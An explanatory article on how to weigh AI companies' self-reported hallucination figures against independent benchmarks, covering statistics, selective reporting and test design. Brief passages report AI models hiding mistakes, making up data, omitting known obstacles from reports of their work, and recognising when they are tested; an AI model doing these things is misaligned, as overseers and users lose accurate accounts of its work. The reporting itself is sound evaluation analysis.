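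Scores on old and new test questions can differ widely, as an example from computer security shows. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known software vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7%. OpenAI suspected that exposure to historical vulnerabilities in training had inflated such results, so it also tested the models on vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Sol succeeded on at most 5.5% of these. The gap does not measure inflation alone, because the new tasks may also have been harder and the two tests measure success slightly differently.

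A test can influence a model even if its questions never enter the training data. In August, OpenAI described its prompt sets as a way to provide "a sensitive research signal over time". Researchers who use the flagged conversations to choose between training methods will tend to pick the methods that work best on those conversations. Some of their advantage will carry over to other questions, but some will be luck.

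Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model on 500 conversations from the earlier example, where the expected error rate is 31%. If chance affects each version's result independently, the lowest measured error rate will be about 28%. If the developer chose that version and reported its score, it would appear to make 10% fewer errors than an equally good old model. The developer can avoid this by testing the chosen version on conversations that were not used to choose it.

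## How much weight a company's own figure deserves

In a self-reported evaluation, a company tests its own model. It picks the prompts, builds the grader and decides which results to publish. Most of OpenAI's factuality figures come from such evaluations. These figures may be accurate and still mislead readers who take them to mean more than the tests measured.

### Seven questions to ask about a figure

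The order of these questions matters because an early answer can make the later ones irrelevant. For example, a small margin of error does not help if the test did not count factual errors.

1. What did the company count? It may have counted false claims, answers with any error, or answers with a major error. "Hallucination" may also mean something other than a false statement about the world.
2. Which prompts did it use? Readers need to know how many there were, where they came from and how the company chose them.
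3. Which model is the baseline? Beating a weak predecessor, as GPT-5 did with o3, may only reverse an earlier decline.
4. Which settings did each model have? Web search, reasoning effort and instructions can all change the error rate.
5. Who or what judged the claims? If it was a model, readers need to know how often it missed errors and how often it rejected true claims.
6. How uncertain is the result? A confidence interval is best, but even the number of conversations helps.
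7. What did the company leave out? Common omissions are absolute rates, answer lengths, refusals and tests that appeared in earlier reports.

The size of a reported improvement can depend heavily on which earlier model is used as the baseline. According to AIgazine, OpenAI reported false-claim rates of 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.2's rate is 47% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 27% lower than GPT-5's, because GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5.

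### The questions applied to GPT-5.5 Instant

The May 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant is a good test case because millions of people use the model and OpenAI gives precise percentages. It reports 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in flagged conversations. The table shows how fully each question can be answered from OpenAI's text.

| Question | What the text states | What it leaves open |
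| --- | --- | --- |
| What was counted | "Hallucinated claims" and "inaccurate claims" | Whether the terms mean the same thing, and whether the figures compare counts or shares |
| Prompts | High-stakes prompts in areas like medicine, law and finance; conversations that users flagged | How many prompts, and how OpenAI chose them |
| Baseline | GPT-5.3 Instant | Little |
| Settings | Nothing | Whether the models could search the web |
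| Judge | "Internal evaluations" | Whether people or a model judged the claims, and how accurately |
| Uncertainty | Nothing | The margin of error |
| Omissions | – | Absolute rates, number of claims, refusals, results on everyday prompts |

Only the question about the baseline gets a full answer. GPT-5.3 Instant was a fair choice because it was the direct predecessor; the system card explains that there was no GPT-5.4 Instant. The card also fills some of the other gaps, as described earlier, but many people will read only the announcement.

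The missing settings matter because, if search was on, part of the 52.5% may come from the model searching at better moments. A developer who uses it without search would not get that part.

The announcement also describes significant improvements in factuality "across the board", but both of its figures come from difficult prompts, and it gives none for everyday questions.

OpenAI's figure of 52.5% looks more precise than it can be. Even if all errors were independent, OpenAI would have needed about ten million false claims from the old model to justify the decimal place. About 1,100 would be enough for a margin of error of 5 percentage points.

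OpenAI's August system card for the updated GPT-5.6 models does much better. It describes three sets of prompts, names the type of grader, reports two error rates and calls GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement statistically significant. Its text still omits the number of prompts and any measure of the grader's accuracy.

OpenAI then published less. The Astra card in September covered only the flagged conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for an October update, also lists them as its only hallucination test. There may be an innocent reason, such as scores on the other sets becoming too good to be informative.

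### What the "internal hallucination benchmark" measures

GPT-6 Astra's launch announcement gives "internal hallucination benchmark" scores of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores probably measure how often the models make false claims about their own abilities, although they look like rates of factual error.

OpenAI does not define the benchmark, but its announcement gives some clues about what it measures. The scores appear in a table of alignment results, next to tests of whether the model circumvents restrictions. In the text on alignment, OpenAI reports that Astra makes fewer misleading claims about its capabilities in a "capability-hallucination evaluation". It also reports that Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its "capabilities and affordances", meaning what it can do and what tools it has. That is close to the ratio of the benchmark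 scores, 12.2 to 4.2, which is 2.9.

Two other tests of false reports, in the Astra system card, fit less well. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed four times as often as Astra in one and ten times as often in the other. The capability test is therefore the best match, though only OpenAI could confirm it.

If this is right, a typical failure would be promising to set a reminder with no way to do so. A developer could largely prevent such failures by training the model to check which tools it has, without reducing how often it gets dates and doses wrong. The 4.2% figure is useful to someone who wants to delegate tasks to Astra, but it is not evidence that Astra's answers about history or medicine are more accurate. It also isn't comparable with the claim-level error rates in OpenAI's earlier reports.

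The label has already caused confusion. *Fortune* called the figure Astra's "reported hallucination rate" without explaining what kind of hallucination it covered.

### Relative and absolute change

The same benchmark also shows that relative and absolute changes can go in opposite directions. Forlini compared archived copies of the Astra announcement and found that OpenAI changed the scores after publishing it on September 3, then changed them back by the next evening.

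| Version | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, later restored | 12.2% | 4.2% | 8.0 points | 66% |
| Temporary revision | 9.4% | 2.0% | 7.4 points | 79% |

The revision lowered both scores, which made the absolute reduction smaller and the relative reduction larger. A company that wanted to advertise the larger percentage reduction would choose the revised scores, even though they imply a smaller drop in failures.

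An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. That much noise matters far more for a score of 4.2% than for one of 80%. If each original score could be off by two points, the relative reduction could be anywhere from 39% to 85%.

The figures for GPT-5.2 show the same problem at even lower rates. The share of false claims fell by 0.7 percentage points, from 1.5% for GPT-5.1 to 0.8%. Because of rounding alone, the relative reduction could be anywhere from 41% to 52%. The share of answers with at least one major error fell from 8.8% to 5.8%, a relative reduction of 34%, or 30 fewer such answers per 1,000 questions.

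Someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs its absolute error rate, and someone deciding whether to pay more for a newer one needs the absolute difference in error rate between the two. Relative reductions are more useful for estimating whether an improvement will carry over to easier prompts, where the absolute difference must be smaller. GPT-5.6 Sol's August improvement held across OpenAI's three sets of prompts, but GPT-5.6 Luna's was about twice as large on one set as on the others, so readers cannot assume that an improvement will carry over.

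### The margin of error when answers contain several claims

Suppose a developer tests two models on 300 conversations, and every answer contains ten claims. The grader finds that 5% of the old model's claims and 3% of the new model's are false, a relative reduction of 40%. If all 3,000 claims were independent, the 95% margin of error for an error rate p would be

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/3,000)

For the old model, this is 0.8 percentage points. But claims in the same answer often depend on each other, so ten claims from one answer give less information than ten claims from ten answers. Statisticians correct for this with the "design effect":

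1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of claims per answer, and ρ measures how strongly the claims in an answer tend to be true or false together. It is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the claims in each answer are always all true or all false. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, and the 3,000 claims give as much information as about 1,070 independent ones. The margin of error is then about 1.7 times as large (the square root of 2.8).

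| Result | 95% interval if claims are independent | 95% interval if ρ is 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model: 5% | 4.2% to 5.8% | 3.7% to 6.3% |
| New model: 3% | 2.4% to 3.6% | 2.0% to 4.0% |
| Relative reduction: 40% | 22% to 54% | 8% to 61% |

With clustered errors, the new model is probably better, but the data fit anything from a slight improvement to a very large one. The developer can narrow the interval by comparing the two models' answers to the same prompts, which an outsider with only the two overall percentages cannot do. If the models' error rates on individual conversations have a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the relative reduction shrinks to between 18% and 56%.

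The developer can calculate the interval without estimating ρ. It draws 300 conversations at random from the original 300, allowing repeats, and recalculates the reduction. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This method, called the bootstrap, accounts for clustering as long as the developer draws whole conversations rather than individual claims.

OpenAI already publishes intervals for some tests. The Astra card reports that GPT-5.5 Thinking resisted 57.0% of one set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, with a 95% interval from 51.9% to 62.1%. The width of that interval implies a set of roughly 360 prompts. The text about flagged conversations gives neither an interval nor a count.

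These intervals account only for chance in which conversations were tested, not for grader mistakes or a biased choice of prompts. Testing more conversations of the same kind would not reduce those problems.

### How company tests go wrong

The best-documented problem is selective reporting. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above the true value, which is about the size of difference researchers usually call statistically significant.

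A company can also publish a score from a different model than the one it releases. Forlini writes that Meta denied reports of doing this with Llama 4, but that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results.

Choosing among tests has a similar effect to choosing among models. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one, and each test has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck. If the company runs 20 independent tests, there is a 40% chance that at least one shows a significant improvement. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many tests the company ran.

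The same model can score differently under different settings. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, Astra scored 63% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with more powerful software. OpenAI's announcement gives the higher score in its table and mentions two changed settings in a footnote. For a while, the announcement also listed GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a security test as 11.5% instead of 5.5%, using a reasoning level that customers could not buy. That change made the older model look better, so not every questionable choice favors the new product.

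OpenAI's announcement describes its scores as "the maximum at any effort". This is reasonable for showing what a model can do, but users do not always choose the best setting, and ChatGPT may behave differently from the versions OpenAI tested. The phrase is also ambiguous for error rates, where lower is better, though OpenAI presumably means the best result.

Contamination, or training on test questions, can also inflate scores. GPT-6 Sol, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol all did much worse on recent software vulnerabilities than on ExploitBench's older ones. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 78.5% to 5.5%, though the newer tasks may also have been harder. A model that has memorized the public answers to a factual test such as SimpleQA will likewise look more knowledgeable than it is.

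Sometimes a company reports a wrong figure by mistake. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench "to correct for a misconfiguration". Astra's score on HealthBench Professional, adjusted for answer length, was 63.4 in the launch announcement and is 64.7 in the corrected card. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5, so Astra's lead grew from 2.9 points to 4.2.

The mistake made OpenAI's product look worse, so deliberate manipulation is unlikely. But it went uncorrected for 19 days after a major launch and hid almost a third of the improvement. OpenAI did not include the old scores or explain the misconfiguration in the change log. Because HealthBench is public, outsiders could at least have noticed that their results differed, but they can't check the results on the flagged conversations this way.

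### Why company tests are still useful

Only the company can see what its users ask. An outside tester can write realistic prompts, but cannot draw a random sample of ChatGPT conversations. The company can also test a new model on live traffic, and the results sometimes contradict those of its other tests. In August, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, scoring 0.901 for safety, down from 0.967. When OpenAI tried the model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses. It published both results and said it would investigate why they differed.

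A company also needs accurate figures for its own decisions. If its grader rewards vague answers, its researchers will build a vaguer model, and customers may leave. So it has a strong reason to get its internal tests right, but not to publish all of them. According to Forlini, OpenAI's research teams calculate the results and send them to a central team for publication, so the figures that guide research may not be the ones the company announces.

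OpenAI has also published results that make it look bad, including the higher error rates of o3. Its original system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases in which its models hid mistakes or made up data, and set out how it would report future incidents of this kind (Constantin, 2026, *Not solved*). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights a finding from the November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

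These disclosures make it less likely that OpenAI invents or reverses its results, but they are weaker evidence that its factuality reporting is complete. Most of them concern safety, where a company may harm itself more by hiding a problem than by admitting it. A fall in factual errors, by contrast, is a selling point, and the company risks little by leaving out a disappointing prompt set.

### What Anthropic and Google publish

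Anthropic's system cards count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately on short factual questions. Wrong answers rose from Claude Mythos 5 to Claude Mythos 5.1, which a single accuracy score would have hidden. But short questions reveal little about errors in long answers.

Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, reports a score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA. That score does not separate wrong answers from questions the model declined to answer. But the questions are public, so anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. Google also developed FACTS, a set of factuality tests, with Kaggle, a data science platform it owns. Kaggle keeps some of the questions private and runs the models itself, which makes contamination less likely.

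OpenAI's prompts are the closest of the three to what people ask a chat model, but they are the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic's breakdown is the most useful for telling whether a model knows more or is more cautious. Since the companies use different questions and scoring, readers cannot rank their models by comparing these reports.

### Ways to make the figures easier to check

The easiest remedy is for companies to publish more about the tests they already run. OpenAI could give the number of conversations, the average number of claims per answer, the refusal rate and a confidence interval without revealing anything about its users. It could also publish each conversation's score without the text, so that outsiders could calculate paired confidence intervals and see whether errors cluster in a few answers.

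Companies could also explain corrections better. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that he would like companies to report what changed in an assessment when they revise its results. OpenAI's system card has a dated change log, which is a good start, but its entries would be more useful if they included the old score, the new score and the cause of the difference.

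Releasing the prompts themselves would let others repeat the test, but conversations can identify people even after a company removes their names, and public prompts can end up in training data. A company could instead release a small sample, or write new prompts that resemble the private ones. Outsiders couldn't use either to reproduce the published figure exactly, but they could judge whether the questions are realistic and the grading is fair.

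Third parties can already rerun public tests. For Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result, the ARC Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, tested the model with both kinds of software. It confirmed OpenAI's 99.9% and also showed how much the score depended on the software. A company rerunning its own test would have had little reason to publish the lower number. But rerunning a public test cannot verify a figure based on private conversations.

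That would require an outside auditor with access to the company's data. OpenAI already gives outsiders early access for other purposes. Before Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research tested its alignment, Gray Swan tested its resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files, and SecureBio tested its biological safeguards. Four private organizations also looked for jailbreaks. The section on hallucinations lists no outside tester.

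The alignment tests also show the limits of such access. Apollo had three days, and the model often recognized that it was being tested, so Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way. A factuality audit would have less of this problem because it can use real conversations as prompts and check the answers against outside sources.

The auditor, not the company, should draw the sample of conversations. It could then estimate the error rate more precisely, for the same number of checks, by sampling separately from the claims the grader marked false and those it accepted. Suppose the grader marked 450 of 10,000 claims false, a rate of 4.5%. The auditor checks 200 of those and 800 of the 9,550 accepted claims. If it finds that 150 of the 200 are false, then about 338 of the 450 are. If it finds that 8 of the 800 are false, the grader missed about 96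 errors. The estimated total is 433 false claims, or 4.3%, with a 95% interval from about 3.6% to 5.0% if errors are independent. Checking 1,000 claims chosen at random from all 10,000 would give a wider interval, from about 3.1% to 5.6%.

In this example, the auditor would confirm the overall rate but also find that a quarter of the reported errors were true claims and that the grader missed more than a fifth of the real errors. It would have to repeat the check on the old model to see whether these mistakes distort the comparison. The audit would take skilled people perhaps a few weeks, which a company that advertises its error rates to hundreds of millions of users can afford. An auditor that depends on the company for its fee and access could still be too lenient, so it should be free to publish its findings without the company's approval.

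### What a company's figure can support alone

A reader can draw some conclusions with reasonable confidence from the company's report alone. The table ranks common conclusions from most to least supported.

| Conclusion | Support from the company's report alone |
| --- | --- |
| The new model did better than the old one on this test | Strong, if both models answered the same prompts under the same grader and the difference is well outside the margin of error |
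| The new model makes fewer factual errors on similar prompts | Moderate, if the claim-level and response-level rates both fall and answers are not much shorter |
| Errors fell by about the stated percentage | Weak, unless the company also reports an interval and the grader's error rates |
| Ordinary users will see a similar reduction | Weak, unless the prompts represent ordinary use and the settings match the product |
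| The model's answers contain errors at the stated rate in everyday use | None if the company chose difficult prompts; moderate if it drew a random sample of real conversations and people checked the grader |
| The model is more accurate than a competitor's | None if the company tested only its own models |

The announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant is good reason to believe that the model beat GPT-5.3 Instant on two difficult sets of prompts. Together with the details in the system card, it is also reason to expect fewer errors on similar medical, legal and financial questions. It would be a mistake to tell a hospital or a law firm that its staff will see half as many errors, because the company's report does not show how the model performs on their questions or how many errors would remain.

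## Checking the claim against independent tests

An outside test can confirm a company's figure only if it measures the same kind of error under similar conditions. OpenAI's 52.5% figure for GPT-5.5 Instant concerns false claims in answers to difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A close check would give that model and GPT-5.3 Instant the same set of such questions and the same access to web search, and have someone outside OpenAI count the true and false claims in every answer.

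The main public tests all differ from this in some way. Some use short questions, some count faults other than false statements, and some test whichever version of a chatbot the public gets that day.

### Short questions and the choice of denominator

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, runs a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience. The test, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), is meant to measure both what a model can recall and whether it abstains when it doesn't know. The original set had 6,000 questions on business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources.

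*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models therefore score lower on it than on the original, although the models have not become worse.

The test produces three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model gets right. The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions. The third figure is the "hallucination rate":

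wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

This formula excludes right answers and measures how often the model gives a wrong answer in the remaining cases. The table shows OpenAI's SimpleQA results for two models under three possible definitions.

| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 75% | 26% | 65% |
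| Questions the model answered | 76% | 54% | 29% |
| Questions it did not get right (AA-Omniscience's definition) | 99% | 33% | 66% |

Someone who saw only the 99% might conclude that nearly everything o4-mini said was false, when it got 24 of every 100 questions right.

A model's hallucination rate can also rise when the model learns more. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40, its rate is 10 wrong answers out of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 20%. If a new version learns the answers to 30 of the questions the old one declined, it gets 80 right and still gets 10 wrong. The rate is now 10/20, or 50%, although users see no more wrong answers than before.

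This is why different models lead on different measures. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The difference implies that it gets about 12 of every 100 questions wrong, so its hallucination rate is about 57%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4.2%, among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly.

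Carbon's accuracy must be below about 69%, or its net score would beat Claude's. The table assumes 60%.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon, if 60% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 79 | 60 |
| Wrong | 12 | 1.7 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4.2% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 67 | 58 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 43 | 55 |

Claude would be the better choice for someone who can check the answers, and Carbon for someone who can't and would lose a lot from a wrong answer.

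A low hallucination rate does not necessarily mean that a model knows much, since a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on v1.1, at 8%. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, at 1%.

The definition also confuses people who write about the results. Voss, citing Stanford's AI Index, writes that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of complex questions. Artificial Analysis listed a 22% hallucination rate for a version of Grok 4.20 in April, but that is a percentage of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, not of all questions. If Grok got half of all the questions right, it gave wrong answers to only about 11% of the total.

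Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private, so it can check for contamination. Models trained on the public questions should do noticeably better on those than on the private ones. Across 86 models, net scores on the two groups had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. A single model could still have done noticeably better on the public questions without moving the average much.

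The main limitation of AA-Omniscience is that it doesn't test long answers. A model that declines to answer a question when it is unsure may still include doubtful details in a biography. The test is therefore a good check on a company's SimpleQA results, but it gives only indirect evidence about OpenAI's claim-level figures.

### Summaries of a supplied document

Vectara, a company that sells software for searching documents, tests whether models add anything to a document when they summarize it. A second model, called HHEM, judges whether the document supports each summary. Voss reports that on Vectara's July 2026 leaderboard, the share of summaries the document did not support was 7% for GPT-5.4, 5% for a Mistral model and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

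A model needs very little knowledge to summarize a page it is given. It mainly has to avoid adding things, and the safest summary is a short one that copies the original wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash can therefore lead GPT-5.4 here even though it is an older, cheaper model, while the same lead would be surprising in a test of knowledge.

Vectara's test measures whether a summary is faithful to the source document, not whether its statements are true. The 7% for GPT-5.4 therefore neither supports nor contradicts OpenAI's claim that the model made 33% fewer false claims than GPT-5.2 in flagged conversations. Vectara's figure is more relevant to a law firm that wants summaries of its own contracts.

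### News, voting and public services

People also ask chatbots about things that change, such as election deadlines or who holds an office. Tests of these answers usually rely on human judges. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries had journalists assess more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

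In the headline result, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, but that figure includes poor sourcing, missing context and opinion presented as fact. According to the summary the EBU (2025) published with the report, 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. The 20% figure is closer to a factual error rate.

Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. Assuming each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. Poor sourcing is a serious problem for a reader who wants to trace a story, but Gemini's higher rate does not show that it made twice as many false statements as the others.

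The BBC had run a similar test earlier in 2025. The full EBU and BBC report compares the BBC's own two rounds, in which the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%, a relative reduction of 27%. Comparing the first round with the 45% from all the broadcasters would give a relative reduction of only 12%, because the larger study added other countries, languages and judges.

The study predates GPT-5.3 Instant and every later OpenAI model, but the EBU was still citing it in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

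*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a newer study of 151,872 answers to common voter questions about 63 races in the US midterm elections of November 2026. The answers came from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the study, which also found significant gaps between answers to English and Spanish questions.

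Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes a report by the US broadcaster NPR, states that in October 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong about a third of the time, Copilot a quarter and ChatGPT a tenth. In one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

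The choice of questions can reverse the impression a test gives of how well chatbots handle misinformation. In late August 2026, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, published a test using fake content and false claims circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation, even after Full Fact had published corrections. Two days later, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reported on a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. This test used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots debunked most of the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

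Both results can be right. State propaganda often repeats stories that journalists have already investigated, so a chatbot with search can find the rebuttal, but a fake image from yesterday may have no rebuttal yet. This difference cannot explain the errors that persisted after Full Fact's corrections, unless the chatbots failed to find the corrections or give them enough weight.

### The same question asked again

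Most tests ask each question once, so a 5% error rate could mean either that a model always gets the same 5% of questions wrong or that it gets every question wrong 5% of the time. A user can often catch the second kind of error by asking again in a new chat, but not the first.

Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* sets out a plan to put the same questions to leading models every day and publish the results in full. The first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, appeared in October 2026. It covers ten weeks of answers to 22 questions, which range from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility", which includes balance and not spreading misinformation.

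Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated rules or figures as current, and several described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. In a few cases, answers to the same question were clearly inconsistent, and one model gave no coherent answer.

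If an answer applies an English rule to Scotland, every sentence in it may still be true in England. A claim-level grader may miss the error if the extracted claim doesn't name the place. Fact checkers who know what the user needs are more likely to notice that the answer fails to say the rule applies only in England.

The benchmark is much weaker for comparing overall error rates. Ten weeks of daily questions would produce about 1,540 answers per chatbot, but 70 answers to the same question provide much less information than one answer to each of 70 questions. With the design effect from the previous section and ρ = 0.5, the 1,540 answers provide about as much information as 43 independent answers. A chatbot that was wrong 10% of the time would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

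*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google DeepMind, measures consistency on tasks that most people find easy. Its 544 prompts come in families of four closely related versions. One prompt shows a picture and asks how many coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers tested 18 models, and Google released the results on November 24, 2026.

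On a single attempt, the top five models got 96% to 98% of prompts right. Given several attempts, all five could solve every family at least once. But when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated attempts and related versions, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) attributes the best score, 92.4%, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol came second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third.

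A fall of this size can happen without any unusual weakness in the model. If a model is right 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 92% of the time.

The way Google chose its prompts resembles OpenAI's use of flagged conversations. Each family began with a prompt that at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got wrong in four attempts. Comparing one of those models with a newer one may therefore favor the newer one. The bias is probably small for the stronger models, since a failure by the weakest of the five was enough to include a prompt.

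Humanity's First Exam barely measures whether a model makes false statements about the world. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and other prompts test arithmetic or following instructions. A good score is evidence that a model performs consistently on simple tasks, but it cannot confirm that the model makes fewer mistakes about medicine or law.

### Why the rankings disagree

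Claude leads AA-Omniscience on accuracy but had the highest reported error rate in the election study. Both results can be correct because the tests have almost nothing in common.

AA-Omniscience tests a specific model on settled facts that it may have learned in training. The election study tested the Claude app on rules that vary by state and change between elections. A model trained on a great deal of law can still give last year's deadline if it does not search or opens an outdated page. The app may also have used a different Claude model from the one at the top of the leaderboard.

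Developers who use a model through a programming interface choose the version, the reasoning effort and the tools. In a consumer app, the company makes most of these choices and can change them at any time. Artificial Analysis lists each reasoning setting separately. For Claude Fable 5.2, the top three settings have similar accuracy, at 79%, 78% and 77%. An app that defaults to a lower setting could be less accurate, and one with a search tool could be more accurate.

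Giving models access to web search can be enough to reverse their ranking. In HalluHard, the test of cited answers described earlier, GPT-5.2-thinking did better than Claude Opus 4.5 without search but worse with it.

A model that gives longer answers can also have more flawed answers than one that gives shorter ones, even if its claims are equally accurate. Judges apply different standards too. The EBU's journalists counted a missing source as a fault, but a grader with an answer key ignores it.

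Readers should choose a test by what they want to check.

| Test | Most useful for checking | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AA-Omniscience | Right, wrong and declined answers to short questions | Long answers |
| Vectara's leaderboard | Whether summaries stick to a document | Truth about the world |
| HalluHard | Claims and citations in long, difficult answers | Everyday questions |
| EBU and BBC study | News answers in many languages | Models released since 2025 |
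| Gardner's election study | Chatbots' answers about current rules | Other subjects |
| Full Fact's benchmark | Changes in answers from day to day | Too few questions for precise rates |
| Humanity's First Exam | Consistency on easy tasks | Mostly not about facts |

### Replaying public conversations

None of these tests uses a representative sample of what people ask ChatGPT. OpenAI has such a sample but can't share it. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether a public collection called WildChat could be used instead. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, from people who agreed to release them in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

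Sheahan and Carroll, who did the work for OpenAI, used this procedure:

1. They drew about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random.
2. They had each of five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, write a new final reply to every conversation.
3. GPT-5 Thinking judged the replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behavior, such as hateful content or a false claim to have finished a task.
4. They compared the resulting rates with estimates from at least about 200,000 real ChatGPT conversations per model.

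The WildChat rates were off by a factor of about three on average. If a behavior appeared in 1% of the new replies, its real rate would typically be between 0.3% and 3%. For 95% of the predictions, the error was at most a factor of about 11. These estimates are imprecise, but they largely separated the very rare behaviors from the fairly common ones. The WildChat test also revealed that GPT-5.1 Thinking had learned to call its search tool as if it were a calculator.

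The results are less encouraging for factual errors. "Fabricated facts" and "concealed uncertainty" belong to a group of six categories, out of 19, whose prediction errors were about 37 times as large as those of the other categories. Sheahan and Carroll consider these six most relevant to agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks, and WildChat has few conversations of that kind. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

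Outsiders face another difficulty because they usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the judge, the average error across the misalignment categories grew only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader who can't see the reasoning can still check whether a date is correct, but can't easily tell whether the model doubted it.

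The study did not measure the share of claims that are false or the share of answers with an error, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how well WildChat would predict either. WildChat is still a promising way to compare two models. An outside group could have both models answer the same conversations, then publish the number of claims, the error rates, the refusals and the answer lengths. The group would need about 3,200 conversations per model, far fewer than Sheahan and Carroll used, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 8% in the share of flawed answers.

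Such a comparison could work even if the absolute rates were wrong. If testing on WildChat tripled both models' error rates, a real fall from 2% to 1% would appear as a fall from 6% to 3%, which is still 50%. But if it tripled the old model's rate and only doubled the new one's, the measured fall would be 67%, from 6% to 2%. There is some reason to worry about this, because when Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models within each category, the WildChat and production rankings agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.57.

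The age of the conversations is also a problem for factual questions, as it is for old flagged conversations. Recent models were trained on data about the events of 2023 and 2024, and some of the right answers have since changed.

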